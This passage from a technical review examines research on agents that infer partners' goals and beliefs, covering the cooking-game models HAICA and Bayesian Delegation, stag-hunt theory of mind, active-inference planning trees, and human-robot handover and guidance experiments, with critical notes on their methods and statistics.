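HAICA's remaining advantage is that it needs no training. Instead, its designers have to specify when each job is possible in the kitchen and which goals it serves.

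### Bayesian Delegation

The second comparison was with Bayesian Delegation, which *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) developed for cooks making salads. The method divides a recipe into sub-tasks, such as chopping the lettuce or putting the tomato on a plate, and an allocation assigns each agent to one of them. With two sub-tasks and two agents, there are four allocations. The agents split the work in two of them and do the same sub-task together in the other two.

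Each agent keeps a probability for every allocation. It initially favours allocations that the team could finish quickly, then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule as it watches everyone's actions, including its own. An action's likelihood is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is now a planner's estimate of how good the action is for a given sub-task and $\beta$ is 1.3. Suppose an agent can step toward the lettuce or the tomato, and the step toward its assigned ingredient is better by 2 units. The probability that it steps toward the lettuce is then 0.93 if it is assigned to the lettuce and 0.07 if it is assigned to the tomato.

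The agent acts on the most probable allocation of sub-tasks. If its partner has a different sub-task, the agent plans its own route while allowing for how the partner will probably move. If they share a sub-task, the agent plans as if a central planner controlled both of them, then carries out its own part. Planning jointly in this way is how the agents discover that they can pass food across a counter.

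Wang and colleagues tested three recipes in each of three kitchens. Pairs of these agents needed 35.3 steps on average, compared with 71.1 for pairs in which each agent chose its own quickest sub-task. Agents that never updated their starting beliefs about the allocation needed only 37.6, so watching the partner made little difference on average. Most of the benefit seems to have come from good starting beliefs and planning. Updating mattered more with three agents, where it reduced the average from 41.3 steps to 34.5, and in recipes that the cooks could complete in several orders.

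Bayesian Delegation also worked with other kinds of partner. Agents that chose the quickest sub-task needed 58.9 steps when paired with a Bayesian Delegation agent, about 12 fewer than when paired with each other. In a separate experiment, 45 people watched pairs of agents and judged what each agent was doing. Bayesian Delegation matched their judgements better than the four alternative models did.

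Pöppel and colleagues ran HAICA in the same nine scenarios, 20 times each, and counted an episode as a success if the pair finished within 100 steps. They also reran Bayesian Delegation with less planning. In the table, the numbers after "Bayesian Delegation" are the maximum number of steps in each simulated plan and the maximum number of simulations.

| Model | Success | Steps | Seconds per episode | Seconds per step |
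|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAICA, no adoption | 76% | 71.4 | 1.54 | 0.02 |
| HAICA, best susceptibilities | 89% | 60.8 | 1.32 | 0.02 |
| Bayesian Delegation, 75/100 | 92% | 36.5 | 2,112 | 55.87 |
| Bayesian Delegation, 10/2 | 86% | 51.0 | 67 | 1.29 |
| Bayesian Delegation, 1/1 | 53% | 77.1 | 21 | 0.27 |

With full planning, Bayesian Delegation succeeded about as often as HAICA and took 40% fewer steps, but an episode took 35 minutes to compute instead of about a second. That is nearly a minute per move, which is too slow for playing with a person. The 10/2 version, a more useful comparison, succeeded nearly as often as HAICA and finished in ten fewer steps, but needed about 50 times as much computing time.

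Some of HAICA's wasted steps came from failing to anticipate the partner. The kitchens contain only as many of each item as the recipe needs. If one HAICA agent picks up the chopped lettuce and the other picks up the plate, both may put their item down for the other agent, then pick something up again, and repeat the cycle. The researchers had to add a penalty for handling an item just after putting it down.

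The 89% success rate probably overstates how well adoption works. Pöppel and colleagues tried all 121 pairs of susceptibilities in each scenario and reported the most successful pair, apparently using the same 20 runs to choose the pair and to measure its success. If every pair had a 50% chance of success on each run, independently of the others, the best would still score about 78% by luck, so selection alone could explain the whole rise from 76% to 89%. The winning pairs also follow no clear pattern, with values such as 0.3 and 1.0 in one scenario and 0 and 0.3 in another. Testing each chosen pair on 20 new runs would show how much of the gain is real.

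### A partner like oneself

HAICA's low-compute inference depends on the partner behaving as the agent itself would. When two routes to the plates are equally short, the path search returns only one. If the partner takes the other route, the agent assigns that step a likelihood of 0.02 under the goal of fetching a plate. If the same step also matches the agent's own route to the tomatoes, the agent infers odds of 45 to 1 that its partner is going for a tomato instead. Two copies of the same program would tend to break such ties in the same way, so testing HAICA with itself largely hides this problem. Bayesian Delegation avoids the problem because its planner gives equally good actions equal likelihoods.

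The agent also assumes that its partner has the same information it has. Unlike the maze agents, a HAICA agent keeps its guess about the partner's goal separate from its own goal until it mixes them. But it uses its own view of the kitchen to work out what it would do in the partner's place, and it has no hidden state for what the partner has seen. So in the experiment with one uninformed cook, the informed cook could not tell whether its partner was reaching for an onion because of an order or because of a guess. If its susceptibility was high, it would give up a correct goal to follow the guess. The experiment avoided this by searching for the best susceptibilities, and the informed agent's was close to zero. An agent meeting a new partner would have to work out for itself which of them knew the orders.

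## Planning with a model of the partner's beliefs

Several groups have built agents that, unlike the cooks, track what their partner knows, or something close to it, and use this to plan.

### Levels of reasoning about a partner

Suppose Ana and Ben have lunch every week at a café, and go to a pub across town when the café is closed. Today Ana has read online that it is closed. She can ask three questions about Ben:

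- What will Ben do? He has gone to the café every week, so she expects him there.
- What does Ben believe? If he has read the notice too, he has a reason to go to the pub.
- What does Ben think Ana believes? If he has read the notice but thinks she hasn't, he will go to the café to find her.

Each question can reverse the answer to the one before, and Ana could keep asking more. *Theory of Mind* (2014) points out that the deeper questions matter only when each person influences the other. If Ben were going out just to eat, he would have no reason to consider what Ana believes, and she would not need the third question.

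Researchers number these levels differently. Pitliya and colleagues call the second question first-order theory of mind and the third higher-order. In some of the robot research, "first-order" refers only to predicting where a teammate will be.

### Hunting a stag

*Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) presents an early model of how deeply an agent should reason about its partner. The model uses game theory and optimal control, not active inference, which Friston later used in the songbird duet. Its game is the stag hunt, in which a hunter can catch a rabbit alone but needs a partner to catch a stag. In the version that people played, a rabbit was worth 10 points to the hunter who caught it and a stag was worth 20 to each hunter. Ignoring the time it takes, the stag is the better target if the probability that the partner will help is above one half.

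A first-order hunter in this model ignores its partner's goals and treats the partner's moves as random. A partner moving at random is unlikely to be beside the stag at the right moment, so the first-order hunter prefers the rabbit. A second-order hunter assumes that its partner is first-order, a third-order hunter assumes that its partner is second-order, and so on. In a simulation on a line of 16 positions, with the rabbit at position 4 and the stag at position 12, pairs of first-order hunters gathered at the rabbit and pairs of high-order hunters gathered at the stag.

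The best reply to a partner of order $k$ is to play at order $k+1$, so two hunters who kept adjusting to each other would keep raising their orders forever. The songbirds avoid this regress by sharing one model. Yoshida and colleagues instead give each hunter a prior that rules out partners above some order $K$, so the hunter never goes above $K+1$, but it also cannot recognise a partner above order $K$.

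A hunter infers its partner's order by applying Bayes' rule to the partner's moves. Suppose a low-order partner would take a certain kind of step with probability 0.7 and a high-order partner with probability 0.4. Five such steps multiply the odds that the partner is low-order by about 16, while a step that both types are equally likely to take leaves the odds unchanged.

In simulations with fixed orders, the right answer became clear only after about 60 moves. Both hunters started at position 1, so their first moves took them toward both the rabbit and the stag, just as the central corridor of the button maze leads to both buttons. When the hunters adapted to each other, with bounds of $K=4$ and $K=3$, they settled on the right orders after about 20 moves.

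Yoshida and colleagues then had six people play 40 rounds each on a grid, alternating between a computer partner that usually went for rabbits and one that chased the stag. Models in which the player infers the partner's order explained the choices much better than models in which the player keeps to a fixed order, and the best-fitting bound was $K=5$.

That is good evidence that people adapted to their partners, but not that they reasoned through five levels. The stag-chasing computer played at order 5, so a player who only noticed which partner helped with stags would have made similar choices. None of the 16 models in the comparison represented such a player. The higher orders are also hard to tell apart in the simplified hunt, because the values that guide a hunter are nearly identical from the fourth order up. Studies of one-shot games usually find that people reason through at most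 two or three levels, although Yoshida and colleagues note that those studies count levels differently.

The comparison with fixed orders also helped to tell apart two kinds of hunter. Yoshida and colleagues show that simple hunters who value their partner's reward can settle into the same behaviour as self-interested hunters with theory of mind, in which case the two differ only in how they adjust before settling.

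Later studies disagree on whether deeper theory of mind always helps. In *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* (2021), simulated hunters with humanlike attitudes to risk preferred the stag more strongly as their theory-of-mind level rose. But in *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Alon (2026) reports that too much theory of mind can make an agent act as if it were paranoid, seeing intentions in unintentional behaviour.

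The hunters know from the start what each prey is worth to their partner. They infer how the partner reasons, not what it wants.

### Two agents on a ring

*An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor, 2021) simulates two active-inference agents on a ring of 60 cells. Each agent has two targets, one shared with its partner and one of its own. At each time step, an agent can stay put or move one cell in either direction.

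The agents do not know where on the ring they are. Each has a yes-or-no sensor that is more likely to detect a chemical in one region than elsewhere. The strong agent has a sensitivity of 0.99 and the weak agent 0.05. Each agent also sees how far away its partner is and which way the partner last moved.

Theory of mind lets the weak agent use its partner as a landmark. The weak agent knows its partner's targets and assumes that the partner tends to stay in places it likes. It expects the partner to stay put with probability 0.9 at its favourite cell, but with probability 0.45 at a cell it likes half as much, where it will probably move toward the more attractive neighbouring cell. So if the partner stops moving, it has probably reached a target, and a weak agent seven cells away can work out its own position. This reverses the problem in the button maze, because here the agent knows what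 its partner wants and infers where both of them are.

A parameter called alterity limits how much the agent relies on its partner. In the formula that Kaufmann and colleagues use, the agent flattens its belief about the partner before combining it with its own:

$$\Theta_\alpha(q) = \alpha q + \frac{1-\alpha}{N}$$

where $q$ is the probability of a cell, $N$ is the number of cells and $\alpha$ is the alterity. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and 60 cells, the result always lies between 0.013 and 0.213, so the partner's behaviour can favour one cell over another by at most 16 to 1 at each step. With $\alpha = 0$ it has no influence. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a high value could lead to "the blind leading the blind", with an agent following a partner that is confident but wrong. The susceptibility parameter in the cooking game carries a similar risk.

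The researchers ran four versions of the simulation, each 180 times from starting positions spread around the ring. Only the weak agent ever had theory of mind. In the versions with goal alignment, neither agent had private targets.

| | Private targets kept | Private targets removed |
|---|---|---|
| No theory of mind | The weak agent is slow to find a target | The team score improves, but the weak agent remains slow |
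| Weak agent has theory of mind | The weak agent finds a target faster, but the team score does not improve | Both the weak agent and the team do best |

Removing the private targets also makes the partner easier to interpret. A partner with two targets may have stopped at either, which leaves the weak agent with two possible positions for itself instead of one.

The improvement in the team score is less informative, because that score rewards agents for ending near the shared target. Agents that keep their private targets choose the shared one only about half the time. Kaufmann and colleagues selected the shared target themselves and told both agents which targets were shared, although they write that alignment emerges from the agents' own dynamics.

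Kaufmann and colleagues describe the agents as using second-order theory of mind, meaning that an agent considers what its partner thinks about it. In the equations, this amounts to flattening the agent's belief about its own position with $\alpha^2$ instead of $\alpha$. The agent has no separate model of what its partner believes about its position, so it could not represent a partner that was mistaken about where the agent was. Kaufmann and colleagues call the simulations exploratory and report most of the results qualitatively.

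### Four sets of beliefs

Pitliya and colleagues aimed to represent that kind of mistake. Their focal agent keeps four sets of beliefs. The table shows these for an agent that has just eaten an apple while its partner was elsewhere.

| Belief set | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Own self | The focal agent's own state | It is in the bottom-right corner |
| Own world | What it believes about everything else | The apple in that corner is gone |
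| Partner's self | What it believes about the partner's state | The partner is in the top-right corner |
| Partner's world | What it thinks the partner believes about everything else | The apple is still there |

The focal agent can combine these sets in different ways. It can combine the partner's position with the partner's view of the world to infer that the partner expects to see an apple in the corner. If it uses its own view instead, it can predict that the partner will arrive and see nothing there.

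### The planning tree

The focal agent plans by building a tree of possible futures. The method extends sophisticated inference, a version of active inference in which an agent considers what it would believe after each possible action and observation, and then plans onward from those beliefs. Pitliya and colleagues add the partner's actions and observations to the tree. Each round of planning has five steps:

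1. The focal agent lists the actions its partner could take and scores them using the partner's supposed beliefs and goals. It also works out how each action would change the partner's beliefs.
2. For each of those actions, it updates its own view of the world to include the consequences, such as an apple disappearing. Then it scores its own possible actions.
3. It predicts what it would observe after each pair of actions, and what it would then believe.
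4. It predicts what its partner would observe, from the partner's position and its own view of the world, and updates the beliefs it attributes to the partner.
5. It passes the scores back up the tree, averages over its partner's likely actions, and chooses its own.

To plan further ahead, the agent repeats the first four steps from the end of each branch before passing the scores back. The score of a branch is the expected free energy

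$$G_\tau = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\ln P(o^{f}_{\tau+1}\mid C^{f}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(s^{f}_{\tau+1}\mid o^{f}_{\tau+1})\,\|\,Q(s^{f}_{\tau+1})\big]\Big] + \mathbb{E}\big[G_{\tau+1}\big]$$

where $f$ marks the focal agent's own observations, states and preferences. The first two terms are the pragmatic and epistemic values with their signs reversed. The last term is the average score of whatever follows, and it makes the formula recursive, because $G_{\tau+1}$ has the same three parts.

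The partner affects this score because the averages are taken over both agents' actions and observations. The focal agent predicts the partner's actions from the partner's preferences, $C^o$, but only its own preferences, $C^f$, count toward the total. Unlike the agents of Albarracin and colleagues, it gives no weight to its partner's success.

### Swapping corners and finding apples

Pitliya and colleagues tested the agent in two tasks on a grid of nine cells. In each task, they compared a pair of ordinary active-inference agents with a pair in which one agent had theory of mind.

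In the first task, the agents start in opposite corners and have to swap places. They can move in eight directions or stay put. The shortest route takes two moves through the centre, but agents that enter the same cell are stuck there permanently. The two ordinary agents both went to the centre and got stuck. The agent with theory of mind predicted that its partner would go through the centre and took a route around it, so both reached their corners. Neither agent had a built-in preference for avoiding collisions as such.

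In the second task, the agents look for apples. Apples can grow in the top and bottom rows, with a 25% chance per time step, and an agent can see an apple only when it is in the same cell. Both agents know there is an apple in the bottom-right corner and start equally far from it. The two ordinary agents went for that apple, and only one ate it. The agent with theory of mind left it to its partner and explored another cell, choosing its first move with a probability of 0.95, and both agents ate.

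In both tasks, the modellers told the focal agent its partner's goal. The agent used only first-order reasoning, considering what its partner believed but not what its partner thought the agent believed. Its partner never had theory of mind. Pitliya and colleagues illustrate the results with sample runs and report no success rates over repeated runs or statistical comparisons. They acknowledge all these limits and propose that future agents learn their partner's preferences.

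The ordinary agents were also a weak baseline. In the corner task, they assumed that their partner was equally likely to make any of its four valid moves, including staying put, so they gave it only a one-in-four chance of moving to the centre. To see how much this matters, suppose that lower scores are better, and that going through the centre scores 1 if it is clear and 4 if the agents collide, while going around scores 2.

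| Assumption about the partner | Chance it enters the centre | Score for the centre | Score for going around |
|---|---|---|---|
| It moves at random | 25% | 1.75 | 2 |
| It heads for its goal | 90% | 3.7 | 2 |

The second agent avoids the collision because it expects its partner to take the shortest path, and it can expect this without considering what the partner believes. A baseline agent with the same expectation would have tested whether separate beliefs and recursive planning add anything to the assumption that a partner pursues its goal. They may well add nothing in these two tasks.

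Neither task gives the agents different knowledge at the start. In the corner task, both agents can see both positions at all times, and in the apple task, they begin with identical beliefs about where the apples are. The partner's beliefs therefore match the focal agent's at the decisive choice. A better test of modelling the partner's beliefs separately would remove the corner apple and tell only the focal agent. An agent that models its partner's beliefs separately should predict that the partner will still go to the corner, leaving the other cells free to search. If it used one set of beliefs for both agents, it would expect its partner to search elsewhere too.

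The agent also learned nothing from its partner's behaviour before making that choice. Pitliya and colleagues describe their agents as inferring others' beliefs solely from observable behaviour, but their planning trees show the focal agent choosing to go around the centre, or away from the known apple, at the first time step, before its partner had moved.

The same planner could be adapted to infer goals. The first step of the tree already gives the probability of each of the partner's actions under a given goal, so the agent could run that step once for each possible goal and apply Bayes' rule to the action it observes. Suppose the partner wants to reach either the opposite corner or a neighbouring one. It might enter the centre with probability 0.9 if its goal is the opposite corner. If its goal is the neighbouring corner, the probability might be 0.5, because on this grid a diagonal path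 through the centre is as short as the path along the edge. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, a move to the centre would raise the probability of the opposite corner only to 0.64.

It is also unclear what would happen if both agents had theory of mind. A first-order agent models its partner as an ordinary planner, so each would expect the other to go for the known apple. Both would then probably explore elsewhere and leave the apple uneaten, much as the two highly susceptible cooks each waited for the other to lead. To avoid this, at least one agent would have to model what its partner expects it to do.

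### The cost of looking ahead

In the corner task, each agent has nine possible moves, including those that would take it off the grid, and plans up to three steps ahead. Without any shortcuts, the number of action sequences grows as follows:

| Agents in the plan | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 81 | 729 |
| 2 | 81 | 6,561 | 531,441 |
| 3 | 729 | 531,441 | 387,420,489 |

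These figures exclude the different observations that could follow each action, which add further branches. The agents in the button maze avoid the problem because their modellers gave them a list of only 25 joint plans.

Pitliya and colleagues reduce the number by pruning, or dropping actions and observations that seem unlikely. If each of two agents kept only its three best actions at every step, the three-step total would fall from 531,441 to 729. But pruning can remove an unlikely but disastrous move by the partner, and an agent that is wrong about its partner's goal will prune the wrong branches.

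Each additional level of recursion multiplies the work. An agent choosing among nine actions might consider nine replies to each, and then nine replies to each of those, so a single step would require 9, 81 or 729 evaluations depending on the depth. To avoid this growth, a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drops the nesting, represents all the agents' beliefs together as one point in a low-dimensional space, and tracks how the point moves. This makes large groups easier to handle, but the method covers only the agents' beliefs about the world, not their beliefs about one another's beliefs.

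### Robot teams without radio

Robots that can communicate do not need most of this belief modeling. In *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference* (2026), a robot that has committed to a plan broadcasts how much information it expects the team to gain from it. The others add this to their shared model and plan their own exploration around it. They do not need to know how the sender's sensors work or how it moves, let alone infer its beliefs.

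Bramblett, Reasoner and Bezzo (2025), in *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems*, study teams that must coordinate without exchanging messages, for instance underwater or in space. Each robot assigns probabilities to goal configurations, which are combinations of the robots' goals. It therefore has to infer where its teammates are going, whereas the focal agent of Pitliya and colleagues already knows. It also considers the situation from its teammates' viewpoints, because a robot's movement can inform only teammates that can see it.

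Bramblett and colleagues compared this higher-order reasoning with zero-order and first-order versions in simulated teams of several sizes, and report that it did better than both. They plot the success rates but do not give percentages. They also ran the method on ROSbots, which are small wheeled robots, but present these trials as sample runs, so the trials show that the method can run on real robots but not how often it works on them.

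The number of configurations limits team size. If each robot can go to any of five goals, three robots have 125 possible configurations and six have 15,625.

*Higher Order Reasoning for Collaborative Communicationless Mobile Robot Operations* (Reasoner and Bezzo, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, replaces active inference with a logic of knowledge and belief and a search over a few behaviours: explore, go to the task, wait there, or fetch a teammate. The robots must find a task at an unknown location and all be present to complete it.

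In one example, a blue robot finds the task first and goes to fetch a red robot, which it expects would take the longest to find the task. A green robot then arrives and infers from blue's likely path that blue has probably already been there. Green reconstructs the choice blue would have made, which requires considering what blue believed about red. It concludes that blue has gone to fetch red, so it waits.

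A robot can fetch a teammate without sending a message, and the teammate does not have to infer the robot's purpose. Each robot follows a rule to head away from any teammate that appears unexpectedly. To send a teammate toward the task, a robot therefore approaches it from the side opposite the task and comes just within sensor range.

Reasoner and Bezzo keep the recursion manageable by limiting the kinds of belief a robot tracks. Each robot predicts where each teammate is, what each teammate believes about that robot, and what each teammate believes about every other teammate. This takes 12 sets of predictions in a team of four and 90 in a team of ten. A robot also keeps a probability for every combination of teammates that may have found the task. The number of combinations doubles with each extra robot, from 8 for three robots to 1,024 for ten.

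The evaluation covered 600 simulated trials with two, three or four robots, and half of the trials included obstacles. The new method was as fast as or faster than a first-order baseline in 93.3% of trials and slower in about 40. The ties include trials in which a robot decided that fetching a teammate would not help. When a robot did fetch a teammate, the team finished 169 seconds (20.8%) sooner on average. That average seems to cover only the trials that improved, so the typical benefit of deciding to fetch is probably smaller.

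Reasoner and Bezzo also tested teams of two and three real robots in an area of four square metres. In the run they describe, the team finished in 115 seconds, while the baseline took 199. They report a 57.8% reduction, but 115 is 57.8% of 199, so the actual reduction is 42%.

The baseline robots predict where their teammates are and explore elsewhere, but they never fetch anyone. The comparison therefore combines two changes, the ability to fetch teammates and deeper reasoning about when to do so. Testing a robot that could fetch teammates but relied only on first-order predictions would separate the effects of these changes. This robot would still save time whenever it found the task first. It should do worse in cases like the green robot's, where a robot arrives second and might set off after a teammate that another robot is already fetching.

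## Robots, human partners and object handover

The robots in these teams all follow the same rules, so each can work out what a teammate would choose. A robot working with a person can't rely on shared rules. It has to infer what the person wants from noisy signals, and the person may change their mind or adjust to the robot in the meantime.

### Handing over an object

*Towards Self-Supervised Intent Recognition in Human-Robot Collaboration using Active Inference* (Warnakulasuriya, Plosila and Haghbayan, 2026) applies active inference to a robot that hands objects to a person. The model is discrete, like that of the maze agents. The person's intention is a hidden state, and the robot observes the person's position, hand movements and the fading of their voice commands. The fading is used as a proxy for changing trust, but it is ambiguous, because people may stop giving commands when they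 trust the robot to manage or when they have given up on it.

The robot receives no rewards, rules or corrections. It learns new transitions between hidden states, and relearns them when the context shifts abruptly. These transitions affect how quickly a robot can notice that a person has changed their mind. For example, a robot might be 95% sure that a person wants a cup when the person makes a gesture that is four times as likely from someone who wants a wrench. If the robot assumes that people never change their minds, it needs three such gestures before the wrench becomes the more likely goal. If it allows a 20% chance of a change before each gesture, it needs only one, but a single stray movement can then mislead it.

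In simulation, the robot succeeded 86% of the time when it faced only epistemic uncertainty (gaps in its knowledge that more observations could fill). The rate was 79% when it also faced aleatoric uncertainty (randomness that remains however much the robot learns). On a real Franka Emika Panda arm, with noise that the model did not include, the robot reached about 68% accuracy in a handover task.

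The 68% accuracy is hard to judge because the abstract doesn't report the number of trials, participants or possible intentions, or give a chance level or baseline. Guessing would be right 50% of the time with two possible intentions and 20% of the time with five. With 50 trials, the standard error would be about seven percentage points. The abstract also calls the simulation figures success rates and the robot's figure an accuracy, so the drop from 79% to 68% may not measure how much worse the method performs on a real arm.

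Warnakulasuriya and colleagues conclude that the robot can infer intent from ambiguous gestures much as people do. Researchers could test this directly by showing people the same gestures and comparing their guesses with the robot's, as Qian and colleagues did with recorded reaches.

### Succeeding without knowing the goal

A handover can succeed even if the robot has misread the person's goal, for instance if the person accepts whatever it offers. Paterson, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured success and goal inference separately in *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm*, although both the arm and the user were simulated.

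The arm lies among four circles, and the user wants it to touch two of them at the same time but doesn't tell the robot which two. Before each movement, the robot previews the candidate plan for which it expects the user's feedback to be most informative, and the user replies that the plan is satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the six possible pairs. From these it calculates how likely each circle is to be a target, and a separate controller uses those four probabilities to plan the movement.

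The controller succeeded in 97.9% of 576 runs when the researchers told it the right pair, and in 73.4% when the robot had to ask. The table shows how often the robot's most probable pair at the end of a run was the right one, for arms with different numbers of links. Guessing would be right 17% of the time.

| Links in the arm | Task success | Right pair identified |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 29% |
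| 4 | 77% | 47% |
| 5 | 72% | 25% |
| 6 | 78% | 17% |

The six-link arm had the highest success rate, although its best guess about the user's goal was no better than chance. Touching extra circles carried no penalty, so an arm that covered much of the grid could satisfy the user even if the robot had not identified the circles that mattered. The robot had many chances to identify them, since half of the successful six-link runs took more than 50 questions.

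Paterson and colleagues stress that completing the task and identifying the goal are different results. A third condition, in which the robot asked nothing and gave every circle a probability of 0.5, would provide a baseline for the 73.4% success rate and show how much the answers helped.

The simulated user also answers as no person could. It judges each preview against all 32 or 64 plans the robot is considering, and each plan covers only about a tenth of a second of movement. The robot knows the formula behind these answers, except for the user's goal. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested real human behaviour or a user who differs from the robot's model.

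### Intentions in a recurrent network

Jun Tani's group at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology studies robots that infer a partner's intention from sight or touch. The robots use recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one moment to the next and so can learn sequences of movement. The network's latent state, its internal summary of the current movement, serves as the robot's intention. The network uses this state to predict how the robot's joints will move next, and the motors carry out the prediction.

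When a partner does something unexpected, the robot revises its latent state to explain the last few seconds better. In most of the group's studies, the revision minimises

$$F = w\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q(z)\,\|\,p(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{q(z)}[\ln p(x\mid z)]$$

where $z$ is the latent state, $x$ is what the robot senses, $p(z)$ is the state it expected from its training, and $q(z)$ is the revised state. This is variational free energy with a weight, $w$, on the first term. The group calls $w$ the meta-prior, and it sets how strongly the robot holds to its prior.

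In a simplified version with a single number, a robot expects its hand at position 0 and senses it at position 10. If both sources are otherwise equally precise, the robot estimates the position as $10/(1+w)$, where $w$ is the weight on its expectation relative to what it senses. The estimate is 9.1 when $w$ is 0.1, 5 when $w$ is 1, and 0.9 when $w$ is 10. The robot acts on this estimate, so it tends to follow its partner when $w$ is low and lead when $w$ is high.

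The weight $w$ has a different effect during training. A network trained with a low $w$ learns vague expectations and produces noisier movements, while one trained with a high $w$ learns precise expectations. Values of $w$ are not comparable across the group's experiments, since 0.1 makes a robot stubborn in one study and compliant in another.

### Two robots with opposite habits

In *Leading or Following?*, Wirkuttis and Tani (2021) paired two simulated humanoids that had each learned three arm movements, A, B and C. After A, the first robot went on to C 80% of the time, and the second went on to B 80% of the time. Each robot saw the positions of its partner's hands and tried to match the partner's movements.

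The researchers trained networks with $w$ set to 0.005 (a weak prior) or 3.4 (a strong one), then measured how often the robots matched when at least one was performing B or C.

| Pair | Matching on B or C |
|---|---|
| One strong prior, one weak | 56% |
| Both weak | 42% |
| Both strong | 31% |
| Chance, if both keep their habits | 32% |

Only the first pair did significantly better than chance. Its follower performed B 70% of the time, compared with 22% when alone, so it gave up its habit.

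It is less clear that the follower inferred each of the leader's choices. The chance level of 32% assumes that both robots keep their original habits. If the leader chose B 75% of the time, as it did alone, and the follower chose B 70% of the time regardless of the leader's current choice, they would match about 60% of the time. The follower may have learned the leader's general preference without inferring each choice. This comparison is rough, because the measure probably also counts moments when one robot has moved on from A and the other has not.

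The follower also has no separate hidden state for its partner's goal. Its training data for the partner's hands are a mirror image of its own movements, so one latent state predicts both bodies. Like the songbirds, the robots assume that both partners are doing the same thing.

In a later study, *Turn-Taking Mechanisms in Imitative Interaction*, Wirkuttis, Ohata and Tani (2023) trained all the networks with strong priors and changed $w$ only when the robots met. They tested every combination of 50 values of $w$ for each robot, with five sets of networks and 1,000 time steps per run. When both priors were strong, the robots ignored each other. When only one was strong, that robot led. When both were weak or intermediate, the robots took turns leading at irregular moments.

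When neither robot's $w$ exceeded about 1.5, the pair performed the same movement more than 80% of the time on average. Both robots spent about 49% of their time on A, where they had no reason to differ. Even if they always performed A together, they must have matched on at least 60% of the remaining steps.

Two compliant robots did much better here than in 2021, probably because their training had given them precise movements they could default to. They also did not deadlock as the two highly susceptible cooks did, because copying a partner is always a correct response in an imitation task.

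The researchers also made the two weights change slowly, one rising as the other fell. The robots then took orderly turns, and the direction of influence between them switched with the weights. But the researchers imposed this rhythm, much as Friston and Frith imposed the songbirds' two-second schedule, and the robots did not work out for themselves whose turn it was.

### Holding the robot's hands

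The group ran these experiments in simulation because the robots could not revise their latent states fast enough. In the 2021 study, each time step required 200 rounds of optimisation over the previous 70 steps. For the same reason, *Investigation of the Sense of Agency in Social Cognition* (Ohata and Tani, 2020) used recorded movements in place of a human partner. Wirkuttis and colleagues showed some of their results on physical humanoids, but those robots only replayed recorded joint angles and did not react to each other.

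Chame and Tani (2019), in *Cognitive and motor compliance in intentional human-robot interaction*, had already achieved live interaction by limiting the network's computation. The network revised its state four times a second, each time running 28 rounds of optimisation over the previous five seconds of data.

Their robot, a human-sized humanoid called Torobo, could yield to a person in two ways. In motor compliance, a joint follows the person's push once the force passes a threshold. In cognitive compliance, the network changes the robot's intended movement. A robot with only motor compliance would let a person move its arms but try to resume its own movement as soon as the person let go.

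One person took part in 54 trials. In each, the robot intended one of three movements, and the person spent 75 seconds trying to lead it into another. Chame and Tani compared three versions of the network, trained with different values of $w$. A classifier estimated how closely the robot's intention and its actual movement matched the movement the person wanted. The figures for the person are averages over three rounds of trials.

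| Version | Intention, in simulation | Intention, with a person | Movement, with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Moderate | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Flexible | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

With the rigid version, the robot's arms made the person's intended movement about twice as often as the network intended it, because the person was moving the robot by force. Recording only the arms would have made the rigid and flexible versions look equally good, although the flexible one adopted the person's intention more often.

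The simulation results also failed to predict which network would work best with a person. The flexible network adapted best to simulated input but did much worse than the moderate one when a person guided the robot. Chame and Tani explain that it moved erratically and lost the symmetry between its two arms, which made it hard to guide. The study had only one participant, so the ranking could differ for other people, but the gap between 0.84 and 0.35 is large.

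Sawada, Ohata and Tani (2023), in *Human-Robot Kinaesthetic Interaction Based on Free Energy Principle*, measured how hard a person has to push to make the robot Torobo switch from one arm movement to another. The robot learned four repeating arm patterns and how often each follows another. After pattern A, for instance, it repeats A 90% of the time, moves to B 3% of the time and to C 7%. An experimenter held both of the robot's arms and tried to cause particular switches between patterns.

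During each change, the force on the joints rose first. Then the prediction error grew, the latent state moved away from the prior, and finally the network began to predict the new pattern. The researchers repeated this with three trained networks and three values of $w$ during the interaction, with ten changes for each combination. The experimenter needed significantly more force when $w$ was 0.1 than when it was 0.01. In earlier tests, the robot moved noisily when $w$ was below 0.01 and became very hard to redirect when it was above 0.1.

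The connection between $w$ and force follows largely from the robot's controller. At each step, the controller adds two adjustments to the current joint position, one toward the network's prediction and one in the direction of the person's push. A network that holds to its prior keeps predicting the old pattern, so the person has to push harder to change the movement. The experiment shows that this works on a real robot, but any network that was slow to change its predictions would have produced much the same result.

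In a second experiment, the experimenter tried to make the robot switch between patterns in orders it had never seen in training, such as from A directly to D. These switches took more force, and only 24 of 30 attempts succeeded, even with $w$ at its lowest setting. The robot knew pattern D but had learned that it does not follow A, so it resisted the switch.

*Shall We Dance?* (Hashimoto, Tani and Kasahara, 2026) removes this obstacle by not teaching the robot any order for the dance patterns. Its 64-unit network stores each pattern as an attractor, a loop to which the network's state returns after a small disturbance. A visitor holds hands with a custom-built robot and dances. If the visitor switches patterns at any point, the mismatch pushes the network's state from one loop into another. The robot also infers the tempo by treating the speed of its internal dynamics as an unknown.

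Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate this with recordings in which a partner forces the robot to alternate between two patterns and changes the speed. The prediction error rises when the partner pushes, then falls once the robot has switched. The recordings are examples, and the researchers report no success rate or study of visitors' experiences, but they describe the fading resistance as tactile confirmation that the robot has inferred the visitor's intention. Resistance would also fade if the visitor gave up and followed the robot, or if the robot's arms went limp.

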